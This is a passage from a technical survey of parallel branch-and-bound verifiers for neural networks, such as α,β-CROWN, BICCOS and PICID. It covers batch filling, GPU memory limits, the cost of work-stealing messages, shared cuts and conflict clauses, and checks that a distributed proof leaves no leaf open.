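Uneven subtrees still cause problems when there are too few open subproblems to fill a batch. The search starts with only the root. If no child closes, the pool doubles every round and reaches 4,096 after 12 rounds, so the 13th round is the first to fill the batch. The first 12 rounds split a total of 4,095 subproblems and fill an average of 8 percent of each batch.

Ramp-up takes longer when some children close. If a fraction q of them closes in every round, the pool grows by a factor of 2(1 − q).

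| Children that close | Growth per round | Rounds needed to reach 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 15 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 21 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 46 |
| 50% | 1 | Never |

The batch is again only partly full near the end of a proof, when most subtrees have closed and a few long branches remain. In a narrow tree, it never fills. A run needs at least as many rounds as there are splits on the longest path, a lower bound analogous to T∞ in work stealing.

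Suppose, for illustration, that a round takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.01 milliseconds for each subproblem it splits. A full round of 4,096 subproblems then takes 61 milliseconds, about three times as long as a round with one. The table applies these figures to the three trees from the work-stealing section, assuming that the uneven tree never has more than 4,096 open subproblems at once. Each tree has 131,071 subproblems and therefore 65,535 splits.

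| Shape of the tree | Rounds | Average share of the batch in use | Time | Speedup over one split at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even, 16 splits deep | 27 | 59% | 1.2 s | 1,100 |
| Uneven, 200 splits deep | 200 | 8% | 4.7 s | 280 |
| A chain | 65,535 | 0.02% | 1,311 s | 1 |

The measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. With a batch size of 1,024, their verifier averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 branches on the Base network, or 0.57 milliseconds per branch. On the Deep network it averaged 5.69 seconds and only 41 branches, or 138 milliseconds per branch. Deep queries spend much of that time on the first bound, before any split. But a comparison of scoring rules on Deep suggests that extra subproblems add little time while the batch has room. BaBSR's rule raised the average from 41 branches to 205 but the time only from 5.69 to 6.12 seconds. That is 2.6 milliseconds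 for each additional branch, although the two rules also take different amounts of time to choose a split.

Many current benchmark queries have too few subproblems to fill a large batch. In *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), the β-CROWN version of α,β-CROWN visited an average of 1,536 subproblems per verified query on a set of CIFAR-100 image networks, 831 on Tiny ImageNet and 150 on vision transformers. A query with 831 subproblems cannot fill a batch of 4,096. Other queries are far larger. One ACAS Xu query needed 5.5 million subproblems, and a proof that a neural controller keeps a small drone stable needed 1.1 billion with the paper's best method. For queries of that size, ramp-up is a negligible part of the run.

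### Filling the batch sooner

A verifier can shorten ramp-up by splitting a subproblem on several neurons at once. Splitting on k neurons gives 2^k subproblems, one for each combination of phases, so splitting the root on 12 neurons yields 4,096 subproblems in the first round. Xu and colleagues point out that a batch of n subproblems can hold either the children of n/2 different subproblems or the descendants of a single subproblem log₂ n levels down.

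The drawback is that the verifier chooses all 12 neurons before computing any intermediate bounds. It cannot pick a different second neuron for each half, and it may split a half that would have closed right away. In the small network, one split was enough. Splitting on both neurons gives four subproblems, one of which is empty because neuron 1 is inactive only when x is at most 0 and neuron 2 is active only when x is at least 0.5. Without β, the bound for this empty subproblem is −0.75 and it stays open. With a β of 2 for neuron 1, the bound rises to 1.25 and it closes, as do the other three.

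The wasted subproblems take up places in the batch that would have been empty anyway. With the illustrative times above, 12 ordinary ramp-up rounds take 281 milliseconds, while one round with 4,096 children takes about 40, so the verifier may finish sooner even if most of the children are unnecessary. It takes longer on a query that one or two splits would have settled.

Measurements in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* suggest that α,β-CROWN does something similar. In ten rounds on a small MNIST network, it processed 6,236 subproblems with a batch size of 512 and 49,888 with a batch size of 4,096. Starting from a single root and splitting each subproblem in two produces at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 children in ten rounds, so the verifier must have started the count with more than one open subproblem or split on several neurons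 at a time. The total and the batch size both increased by a factor of exactly eight, so the verifier probably adjusts the number of early splits to the batch size.

Other verifiers gather subproblems before the main loop begins or before each pass. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) first searches several trees to produce the initial pool and extra constraints that tighten later bounds. *FocusBranch* (2026) deals with attacks that change only a few pixels, and it splits sets of pixels instead of neurons. It collects subproblems in a buffer that holds two to four times as many as a batch. The buffer holds 1,600 subproblems and the batch 800 for fully connected networks, compared with 800 and 400 for most convolutional networks.

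A verifier can also use free places in a batch for other calculations. Before splitting a subproblem, BaDNB tests up to two candidate neurons in each layer by bounding both children of each candidate. With four layers of ReLUs, a single open subproblem yields up to 16 children to bound. BaDNB then chooses the neuron whose worse child has the best bound, which favors splits that help on both sides and so tends to give a more balanced tree. Some configurations also recompute the ranges of all the neurons in a layer for every child. In the experiments by De Palma and colleagues, this meant computing as many as 45,000 bounds at once.

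### Changing the batch during a run

α,β-CROWN has a setting that enlarges the batch automatically. This reduces the number of rounds in the middle of a large search, when the pool contains more subproblems than fit into one batch. It does nothing for ramp-up or for a narrow tree, where the batch is already too large for the pool.

Another setting removes subproblems from the batch during a round once their bounds are positive. In the example where half of the children closed after 5 of 20 steps, this would save up to 37.5 percent of the work. It may save a smaller share of the time, because the remaining children use less of the GPU and the verifier has to gather their data into a smaller batch.

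Differences in batching and pruning settings can make a comparison misleading. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes an early test in which a version that divides the network's weights between two GPUs appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over a single GPU. This was an artifact of the two versions processing different amounts of work, because the single-GPU version was enlarging its batches and pruning within rounds while the two-GPU version had both settings turned off. The developers added an option that fixes the batch size and disables early stopping and pruning in both versions.

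Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, discards some child subproblems before bounding them. It turns each split into a linear condition on the input and uses these conditions to shrink the child's input box. If a condition cannot hold anywhere in the box, the child is empty and needs no bounding. Clip-and-Verify would discard the empty subproblem in the small network this way.

The method has two versions. One takes less compute and only shrinks the box, and the other, called complete clipping, also tightens the ranges of selected neurons. Zhou and colleagues run complete clipping for the whole batch on the GPU, which took 2.8 milliseconds per round in one test. A general-purpose LP solver took 2.47 seconds for the same job, even when limited to ten iterations.

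Clipping often removes far more subproblems than time:

| Queries | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Networks used in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

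With complete clipping, the verifier visited half as many subproblems on nn4sys but took 80 percent longer. Complete clipping adds computation to each surviving subproblem, and a smaller pool may leave more of the batch unused. The experiments do not separate these two effects. The number of subproblems is a poor measure of a batched verifier's running time, because the time per subproblem depends on how many others are in its batch.

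### Choosing which subproblems to take

The rule for choosing which subproblems to bound next matters only when the pool has more subproblems than the batch size B. Otherwise, the verifier takes them all. With a batch size of 4,096 and a query that never has more than 1,000 open subproblems, every rule gives the same breadth-first search.

When the pool holds more than B subproblems, BaDNB takes the B with the lowest bounds. These probably have the largest subtrees, and starting on them early can shorten the underfilled phase at the end. Suppose the pool contains 40,000 easy subproblems that need one split each and a hard one that leads to a chain of 50 splits. The run takes 50 rounds if the verifier includes the hard one from the start, because the easy ones fill the rest of the first ten batches, and about 60 rounds if it leaves the hard one until last.

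To refute a property quickly, a verifier should start with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) selects them with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising parts of a tree against parts it has hardly explored. The ranking matters less with a large batch, because the verifier can take the first 4,096 candidates at once and the best one only has to be among them. However, the first candidate has to wait for the rest of its batch. If a full round takes three times as long as a round with one subproblem, a verifier with a near-perfect ranking would reach the counterexample sooner with small batches.

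### How much memory a batch needs

The size of the batch is limited by memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* reports the peak for 256x6, an MNIST network with layers of 256 neurons, during ten rounds on an Nvidia A40 card with 48 GB. The peak was 211.7 MB with a batch size of 512 and 1,537.3 MB with a batch size of 4,096. The difference works out at

(1,537.3 − 211.7) / (4,096 − 512) ≈ 0.37 MB

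for each unit of batch size. Subtracting 512 × 0.37 MB from the smaller peak leaves about 22 MB that does not depend on the batch. If the same line continues, a 48 GB card has room for a batch of about

(48,000 − 22) / 0.37 ≈ 130,000.

This extrapolation goes more than 30 times beyond the larger measurement and rests on several assumptions:

- Memory keeps growing in a straight line. Two measurements cannot test this.
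- The pool of waiting subproblems is stored somewhere else.
- The verifier can use the whole card. The measured peak counts only memory that the program was actually using, and PyTorch, the software underneath, reserves more. In another experiment in the same paper it reserved 15 percent more than it used, which would lower the limit to about 113,000.
- The query can supply that many open subproblems. From a single root this takes at least 17 rounds.

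The network's weights take up only about 1.5 MB, or 0.1 percent of the larger peak in memory use, because the whole batch shares one copy. The paper attributes about 1.5 GB, nearly the entire peak, to the optimized slopes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs therefore saved no memory in this test.

Storing the slopes might account for such a figure. Six layers of 256 neurons have 1,536 slopes, which take only 6 KB per child at 4 bytes each. If the verifier bounds nine margins at once and uses separate slopes for each, the total is 55 KB. Adam, the optimizer that Wang and colleagues use, also needs a gradient and two running averages for every slope, which raises the total to about 220 KB per child. Two children would then need 440 KB, somewhat more than the measured 0.37 MB. The paper does not break down its peak memory this way, so part of it may be the coefficients A and other temporary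 data.

Larger networks leave room for far fewer subproblems. On a medium-sized CIFAR-100 ResNet, peak memory use was 960 MB with a batch size of 64. If all of this memory grows with the batch, each unit of batch size takes 15 MB, 40 times as much as for the MNIST network, and a 48 GB card would hold a batch of about 3,200. On a larger ResNet, with 95 MB of weights, the slopes took up more than 4 GB before the verifier made any splits.

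Wang and colleagues had to choose very different batch sizes for different networks on a 24 GB card:

| Network | Batch size | Rounds before the first full batch, at best |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-A (CIFAR-10) | 4,096 | 12 |
| ConvSmall (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 11 |
| Base, Wide and Deep (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 10 |
| CNN-B (CIFAR-10) | 256 | 8 |
| ConvBig (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 4 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 3 |

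Underfilled batches are thus mainly a problem for small networks. A large network fills its batch within a few rounds, and each subproblem involves enough arithmetic to occupy much of the GPU by itself. The problem for large networks is the number of rounds, which reaches the thousands for a tree with 100,000 subproblems.

### Where to keep the pool

An open subproblem needs much less memory while it waits than while the verifier is bounding it, because the gradients, running averages and coefficients are temporary. Most of what remains is neuron ranges and slopes. For the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs, two range limits and one slope per ReLU take 38 KB.

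Even so, a large pool can outgrow the GPU. At 38 KB each, about 630,000 subproblems would fill 24 GB, leaving no space for bounding. Xu and colleagues capped the pool at 12,000 because GPU memory was limited. Wang and colleagues also stop the search when the pool reaches a maximum length. Main memory is usually much larger. Zhou and colleagues ran their input-splitting tests on a machine with 24 GB of GPU memory and 256 GB of main memory. The main memory could hold about 6.7 million subproblems of the same size.

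Keeping the pool in main memory means copying every batch to the GPU and the surviving children back. For the Base network with a batch size of 1,024, this is 39 MB to the GPU and at most 78 MB back. At 25 GB per second, roughly what PCIe 4.0 delivers in practice, both copies take about 5 milliseconds. At the average of 0.57 milliseconds per branch, bounding the 2,048 children should take about a second, so copying would add less than 1 percent to the time.

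The number of separate copies can matter more than the number of bytes. If each copy takes at least 10 microseconds to start, copying ten small pieces for each of 1,024 subproblems takes at least 0.1 seconds in startup time alone. Storing each kind of data for all subproblems in one long array is much faster, because the verifier can then copy a whole block at once.

A verifier that computes neuron ranges only at the root can also store less, by keeping one copy of them for the entire pool and recording only the changes at split neurons. That cuts the 38 KB to about 13 KB. With input splits, a subproblem of an ACAS Xu query can be as small as five input ranges, or 40 bytes, if the verifier recomputes everything else. This suits queries with millions of very quick subproblems. On the ACAS Xu query with 5.5 million of them, α,β-CROWN without clipping spent only 3.5 microseconds on each, and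 copying 38 KB would take almost half that time.

### Experiments with batch size

Xu and colleagues tested batching by running their verifier on a GPU both with a batch size of 1 and with their normal batch sizes, 400 for Base and 200 for Wide and Deep. They grouped the Base queries by how long the LP-based BaBSR took on them.

| Queries | Mean time, one split at a time | Mean time, batched | Speedup |
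|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 94.1 s | 11.9 s | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 361.5 s | 42.0 s | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 1,384.2 s | 633.9 s | 2.2 |
| Wide | 736.6 s | 375.2 s | 2.0 |
| Deep | 287.3 s | 81.6 s | 3.5 |

The low speedups on the hard and Wide queries are partly due to the one-hour limit. In the batched version, 13 percent of the hard queries timed out, and these contribute 468 seconds of the 633.9-second mean. Any query that times out with both batch sizes counts as 3,600 seconds each time, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The easy and medium queries, none of which timed out in the batched version, give a better estimate of the speedup from batching.

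Even there, a batch of 400 made the verifier only about eight times faster. An average easy query had 2,589 branches. If these are individual subproblems, the verifier made about 1,300 splits. Making them one at a time takes 1,300 rounds, while a batch of 400 could take as few as 11, less than a hundredth as many. The running time fell much less because larger rounds take longer, real trees are too uneven to fill every batch, and both versions spend the same time on the first bound, for which Xu and colleagues use 100 gradient steps instead of 10.

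Batching also could not make up for poor bounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the batches but stopped optimizing the slopes, the easy queries took 587 seconds on average, compared with 522 seconds for BaBSR, which used linear programs. The verifier bounded hundreds of subproblems at once, but the bounds were too loose to close enough of those subproblems.

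## What workers send each other and which bounds are worth sharing

When a search runs on several machines, workers must send each other subproblems to balance the load, which isn't necessary within a single GPU batch. They can also share facts they discover, such as narrower neuron ranges. Sharing facts is optional, because no subproblem needs a result from another, but it can spare other workers a lot of bounding. Each message, whether it carries a subproblem or a fact, has to save more time than it takes.

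### Moving one subproblem

The shortest message that defines a subproblem is its list of splits. At 8 bytes per split, enough for the neuron's number and its phase, 30 splits take 240 bytes. At the other extreme, a worker can send the full state, including neuron ranges and optimized parameters. For the MNIST network 256x6, a high estimate of its size is 0.37 MB, the memory used per unit of batch size. Much of that memory holds temporary data that the receiver doesn't need.

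The time for a message is the connection's latency plus the message size divided by the bandwidth:

| Connection | Split list, 240 bytes | Full state, 0.37 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Faster: 10 µs latency, 10 GB per second | 10 µs | 47 µs |
| Slower: 50 µs latency, 1 GB per second | 50 µs | 420 µs |

The list is about 1,500 times smaller than the full state but arrives only five to eight times faster, because nearly all of its transfer time is latency.

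A worker that receives only the list already has the network and the neuron ranges from the root, but it lacks the optimized slopes α and multipliers β. Any proof it produces without them is still correct, but its bound is looser and it needs extra gradient steps to tighten it.

Suppose a worker that receives only the list needs 100 steps instead of the usual 20. At Beta-CROWN's average of 0.44 milliseconds per subproblem on the Base network, one step takes about 22 microseconds, so the 80 extra steps take about 1.8 milliseconds. Sending the full state takes only 37 microseconds longer than sending the list on the faster connection (about 2 steps) and 370 microseconds longer on the slower one (about 17 steps). This comparison is rough because the message size and step time come from different networks, but it favors sending the parameters unless the connection is slow or the inherited values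 save few steps.

The sender can also shrink the message by rounding each slope to a single byte, since any α between 0 and 1 is valid. When it rounds neuron ranges, it must round lower limits down and upper limits up, or the range may exclude values the neuron can take.

Ranges that the sender has narrowed inside a subproblem are especially worth sending because recomputing them takes much longer than sending them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing the ranges by full bound propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Their shortcut, which reuses the linear bounds from the root on a smaller input box, takes 0.3 seconds. The lower and upper limits for all 6,244 neurons total 50 KB, which the faster connection can send in about 15 microseconds.

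### The smallest subtree worth moving

Let h be the delay between a thief's request and the moment the thief starts useful work, including the request, the reply and any extra gradient steps. If the stolen subtree contains w seconds of work, the thief spends a fraction w/(w + h) of its time on useful work. To keep this fraction at 90 percent or more, w must be at least 9h.

| Message and connection | Time per subproblem | Delay h | Smallest subtree |
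|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, faster | 0.44 ms | 0.06 ms | about 1 subproblem |
| Full state, slower | 0.44 ms | 0.47 ms | about 10 |
| Split list, faster | 0.44 ms | 1.78 ms | about 36 |
| Split list, slower | 0.44 ms | 1.86 ms | about 38 |
| ACAS Xu input box of 40 bytes, faster | 3.5 µs | 20 µs | about 51 |

When workers send only the split list, connection speed hardly matters because the extra gradient steps take up nearly all of the delay. In an LP-based verifier such as BaBSR, which averages over two seconds per subproblem, even a single subproblem is worth moving this way.

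Near the end of a run, the victim's remaining work also matters. If the victim has R seconds of work left and gives away w, both workers are done after the larger of R − w and h + w seconds. The transfer helps only if h + w is less than R, so the victim must keep more than h seconds of work.

These times assume that the thief can bound the stolen subproblem as part of a full batch. An idle GPU that steals a single subproblem leaves its batch almost empty, so it should steal hundreds or thousands at once. The full states of 1,024 subproblems total 379 MB. Transferring them takes 38 milliseconds on the faster connection and 380 on the slower one, while bounding them takes about 450.

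### Why the incumbent matters less than in optimization

In optimization, workers usually benefit most from sharing the incumbent, the best solution found so far. In a minimization problem, if the incumbent has a value of 10, workers can discard every subproblem whose lower bound is 10 or more. When one worker finds and shares a solution with a value of 8, the others can discard every subproblem whose lower bound is 8 or more.

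A yes-or-no verification query has a fixed threshold of 0, so a subproblem closes once its bound is positive. Finding an input with a margin of 0.1 when the previous best was 0.3 therefore does not close any subproblems. The experiments in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* set a general MIP solver's cutoff to 0, so that it drops every node with a positive bound.

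The only urgent message is that a worker has found a counterexample. On MNIST, a counterexample is a 784-pixel image that takes about 3 KB, and any receiver can check it by running the network once. If the message takes a millisecond to reach 1,000 workers, they waste a combined second of computing time.

An incumbent, the smallest margin found so far, helps when the task is to compute the exact minimum margin. Suppose the incumbent is 0.3 and the open subproblems have lower bounds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, so all three need more work. If another worker finds an input with a margin of 0.1, workers can close the second and third subproblems immediately.

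Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, use binary search to look for the largest change to an input that a network tolerates. Each proof raises the lower limit on this radius, and each counterexample reduces the upper limit. Workers testing different radii at the same time would benefit from sharing these limits. For example, a counterexample at a radius of 0.03 also refutes the property at 0.04, so a worker testing 0.04 could stop.

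An outdated incumbent slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong. It is still the value of a real solution, but a worse one than the latest, so a worker that uses it discards fewer subproblems than it could. Márton and colleagues, who maximize rather than minimize, give an example in which one subtree has an upper bound of 26. A thread has to search the subtree if its incumbent is 24, but can skip it if it has the newer incumbent of 26. The final answer is 26 either way, because it is the largest value that any thread has found.

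When the search starts with a good solution, workers have fewer improvements to share later. Before the exact search, the program by Márton and colleagues runs a quick heuristic from 3,000 random starting points. On random 70×70 matrices, the median run of this heuristic reached the optimum.

### Facts that hold everywhere and facts that hold in one subtree

Other facts may be true in only part of the tree. A fact is globally valid if it follows from the query alone. If its derivation also used some splits, it is locally valid, and a worker may use it only in subproblems that contain those splits.

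In the small network from the first section, fixing neuron 1 as inactive means that x is at most 0, so the sum in neuron 2 lies between −3 and −1. This range is wrong in the half where neuron 1 is active. If the weight on neuron 2's output were −2 instead of −1, x = 1 would be a counterexample with a margin of −0.75. A worker that used the range −3 to −1 in the active half would treat neuron 2 as inactive, compute a lower bound of 0.25 and close that half despite the counterexample in it.

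To prevent this, the sender can attach to each fact the splits it depends on. The receiver then uses the fact only in subproblems whose own list includes all of those splits.

| Fact | Where it is valid | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes α | Anywhere, though they help most near the subproblem they came from | Verifiers with bound propagation |
| Neuron ranges from the root | The whole query | Any verifier |
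| Neuron ranges narrowed after splits | Subproblems with the same splits | A thief that takes part of that subtree |
| Cuts from a MIP solver at the root | The whole query | Verifiers whose bounding accepts cuts |
| Cuts and clauses from closed subproblems | The whole query | Verifiers whose bounding accepts cuts, or that include a SAT solver |

The facts in the last row depend on the property as well as on the network. They rule out counterexamples, but other inputs may remain. For example, a subproblem with a lower bound of 0.1 cannot contain a counterexample, but it may contain the input with the smallest margin. A worker that computes the exact minimum must therefore not exclude a subproblem merely because its lower bound is positive.

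### Neuron ranges

Narrower ranges at the root make bounds tighter throughout the tree. The parallel method from *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* solves two small MIPs for each neuron, one to maximize its sum and one to minimize it. Each MIP includes only a few preceding layers, and the solver stops early once it proves the neuron can have only one phase.

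The MIPs for each layer use the bounds just found for the previous layer, so the workers have to exchange results after every layer. For 256 neurons with two 8-byte bounds each, this is only 4 KB. Waiting takes longer than sending, because each MIP can run for up to 30 seconds and each neuron needs two, so one slow neuron can delay the next layer by up to a minute.

On 85 MNIST queries, this reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 269, with ranges computed by bound propagation, to 102. A MIP solver then settled 80 of the queries instead of 61, and the average total time fell from 346 to 155 seconds. The newly settled queries included one that no complete verifier in the competition had settled.

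However, tightening took 90 seconds on average with 512 processor threads, or up to 13 thread-hours per query, while bound propagation on a GPU took 5 seconds. The final search also ran on a MIP solver, so the results do not show how much a GPU verifier would gain from the same ranges.

Workers can also share root ranges during the search. A receiver keeps the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit, so the order of messages and any duplicates don't affect the result. A worker that misses an update continues with a wider range, which is still valid.

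### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the simplified network without excluding any real solution. It can relate neurons in different layers and include a variable z for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if active and 0 if inactive. In the small network, neuron 2 can be active only when neuron 1 is, so z₂ ≤ z₁ is a valid cut. It excludes the empty subproblem in which neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active.

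*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which gets its cuts from a general MIP solver. The solver runs on the CPU with branching turned off, while the GPU searches the tree. The two need little coordination because each cut has its own multiplier in bound propagation. Setting the multiplier to zero removes the cut's effect, so the GPU can start without cuts and add them as they arrive. GCP-CROWN was the first method to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds per query on average.

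MIP solvers are too slow for large networks and may return no cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed. If a subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive closes, then any counterexample must have at least one of them active:

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

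In general, if the closed subproblem fixed the neurons in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the cut is

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

Such a cut is valid throughout the query, but sending it to workers on the same tree doesn't help. Every other subproblem in the tree differs from the closed one in the phase of at least one split neuron, so it already satisfies the cut. In the example, all subproblems on the other side of the first split have neuron 1 active, so z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 already holds.

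BICCOS therefore strengthens a cut before using it. It drops the splits that seem to have contributed least to the bound, then recomputes the bound with only the rest. If the new bound still closes the region, the shorter list gives a stronger cut. A cut built from 12 splits excludes one in 4,096 combinations of those neurons' phases. If three of the splits are enough, the cut excludes one in eight, including combinations in other parts of the tree.

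BICCOS also shares cuts between the several shallow trees it searches first. A cut from one tree can close subproblems in another because the trees split the query differently. After a short time, the verifier continues with only the tree it has expanded most often. Parallel workers racing on different trees could exchange cuts for the same reason.

| Benchmark | Verified without cuts | With MIP cuts | With BICCOS |
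|---|---|---|---|
| oval | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| Tiny ImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 |

The gains on the two larger benchmarks are about 4 to 5 percent, but they come from using cuts within one search, so they don't show how much sending cuts between machines would help. Sending them should take little bandwidth, since 500 cuts with ten neurons each, at 8 bytes per neuron, come to 40 KB. BICCOS also lets all subproblems use the same unmodified set of cuts, so each GPU needs only one copy.

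The search order may be a bigger obstacle. BICCOS searches breadth-first because subproblems near the root have short split lists and give more general cuts. In classical work stealing, each worker searches depth-first and tends to close subproblems with long split lists, so the worker would have to drop more splits from each cut.

### Conflict clauses

A conflict clause expresses the same kind of fact in logical form, such as "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes how the verifier NeuralSAT uses these clauses, a technique adapted from SAT solvers, which solve problems in pure logic. NeuralSAT records combinations of phases that cannot contain a counterexample and skips any later subtree that includes a recorded combination. A clause can also force a neuron's phase. If neuron 1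 is inactive in a subproblem, the clause above implies that neuron 3 is active, so the verifier does not need to split on neuron 3.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested how useful clauses are when a verifier passes them from one query to the next. They proved that a clause remains valid if the new query uses the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs are each contained in the old query's. Both halves of an input split meet these conditions, so they can inherit the original query's clauses. But a clause learned for one half may be false in the other half, and therefore in the original range.

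Split-and-Conquer discards all the work of a call that times out. Elsaleh and colleagues partly fixed this in Marabou with a similar scheme in which each new piece inherits the clauses from its timed-out ancestors. The first time limit was 5 seconds, and it grew by a factor of 1.5 after each input split. On 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

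The verifier recorded 7.9 clauses on average. At ten splits per clause, they would fit in a message of about 630 bytes. On average, they closed a subproblem or forced a phase only 1.7 times, which suggests that a few of these uses closed large subtrees. The clauses help without being strengthened because each piece starts a new tree, where the solver would otherwise search the same combinations again.

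The benefit was smaller in other tests. When the verifier searched for the largest tolerable change to MNIST images, reusing clauses made it 1.35 times faster. In a task that identifies which pixels determine a network's classification of a traffic sign, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those 70, the verifier recorded 92 clauses per image but used them only 2.3 times, and during the first 20 seconds it was sometimes slightly slower than without them.

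*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) extends Marabou with another way to get short clauses. When the verifier closes a subproblem, it traces which splits the proof used and leaves the rest out of the clause. PICID gets this shorter list from a proof it already has, so it doesn't need to bound the region again to test the list, as BICCOS does.

PICID can run Split-and-Conquer on several threads, but each thread learns its own clauses and does not share them. On properties that hold, 16 cores made it only 1.5 to 2.2 times faster on average, depending on the benchmark. These averages cover queries that every version compared solved, so many may have been too easy to benefit from 16 cores. Threads may also have learned the same facts repeatedly, but the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

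A thread that shares clauses must include in each one the splits that define its own piece. Suppose its piece has neuron 5 active, and it finds that neuron 8 cannot be inactive there. The clause "neuron 8 is active" is valid only in that piece, but the thread can send everyone the clause "neuron 5 is inactive or neuron 8 is active".

### Making sure that no leaf is missing

A counterexample needs no record of the search, but a proof is valid only if the workers have closed every leaf. On a cluster, a message may get lost, or a machine may fail with thousands of open subproblems in its memory.

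The credit method from the work-stealing section prevents a false proof if a subproblem disappears, but it does not identify which one is missing. It can also allow a false proof if two workers process the same subproblem. Suppose a coordinator mistakes a slow worker for a failed one and gives its half of the query to another worker. If both workers report that half closed, the credits add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 while the other half is still open.

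Recording the split list of each closed subproblem solves both problems. A duplicate report just repeats a list that is already there. To check for gaps, the coordinator merges any two lists that differ only in the phase of their last neuron, which gives the list of their parent. Suppose it has received these three:

- neuron 2 active
- neuron 2 inactive, neuron 7 active
- neuron 2 inactive, neuron 7 inactive, neuron 4 active

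The coordinator can't merge any two of them yet, and the missing subproblem has all three neurons inactive. Once a worker closes that subproblem, the coordinator can merge the two lists that end in neuron 4, then the two that end in neuron 7, then the two that end in neuron 2. The result is the empty list, which stands for the whole query.

The coordinator does not need a list for every leaf. One entry per transferred subtree is enough, provided the workers follow a few rules:

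- The sender keeps a copy of the subtree's split list until it learns that the subtree is closed. A confirmation of receipt is not enough, since the receiver may fail later.
- A worker that has passed on part of its subtree reports the subtree closed only after that part is closed too.
- If a worker fails, the sender hands out the subtree again. Some leaves may get bounded twice, but none is missed.
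- A worker that finds a counterexample leaves the subproblem open until the coordinator confirms the message. If the message gets lost, the run cannot end in a false proof.

With 10,000 transfers and 240 bytes per list, these records take 2.4 MB. A checkpoint can store the same lists.

Threads on one computer can use the simpler rule that each subtree always has exactly one owner. Márton and colleagues enforce this by synchronizing each transfer. If the program crashes, all the threads stop together, so the crash doesn't produce a false result.

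Shared clauses complicate the records because a worker may close a leaf using a clause from another worker. Suppose a worker closes leaf L, sends the resulting clause to others, and fails before reporting L closed. The coordinator gives L to a second worker, which closes it immediately using that clause. The answer is correct, but the recorded argument is circular because the clause used to close L itself depends on L being closed. To avoid this, a worker should store its proof of L before sending the clause. PICID prevents circular arguments within a proof by numbering its intermediate results and letting each one depend only on earlier ones.

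Even complete records do not show that each worker closed its leaves correctly. Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors can turn a negative bound into a positive one. PICID therefore writes a proof that an independent program can check. All threads write to a shared file, and once every piece is closed, one thread adds the steps that combine them. More than 99 percent of the proofs were valid. The checker rejected two proofs in a benchmark of small control networks. On another query in that benchmark, PICID wrongly reported that the property held, but it had marked gaps in the proof where it could not justify a step.

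On ACAS Xu queries that every version solved, proofs from 16 cores took an average of 288 seconds to check, compared with 114 seconds for proofs from the version without parallel workers. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel proofs take longer to check because each worker contributes its own fragments. They plan to let workers share clauses along with their proofs.

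## Spreading one search over several GPUs

A verifier can divide the search tree among several GPUs, so that each bounds different subproblems and the run finishes sooner. This doesn't help if a single subproblem exceeds one GPU's memory. When the network is too large for one GPU, the verifier can divide the network across several, but those GPUs can't then search different parts of the tree.

### Dividing the arithmetic within a layer

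*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, by Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin, takes two methods used to train large models and adapts them to α,β-CROWN. All of its two-GPU tests used 48 GB Nvidia A40 cards.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among GPUs. In the small network from the first section, one GPU could hold the weights of neuron 1 and the other the weights of neuron 2. In the subproblem where neuron 2 is active, both slopes are 1. The first GPU multiplies its output weight, slope and input weight to get 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The second gets −1 × 1 × 2 = −2. The GPUs then add their results to get −1, the coefficient of x found earlier. A pair of layers needs only one such exchange.

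With two GPUs, each stores half the weights and coefficients, so peak memory per GPU nearly halves. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two.

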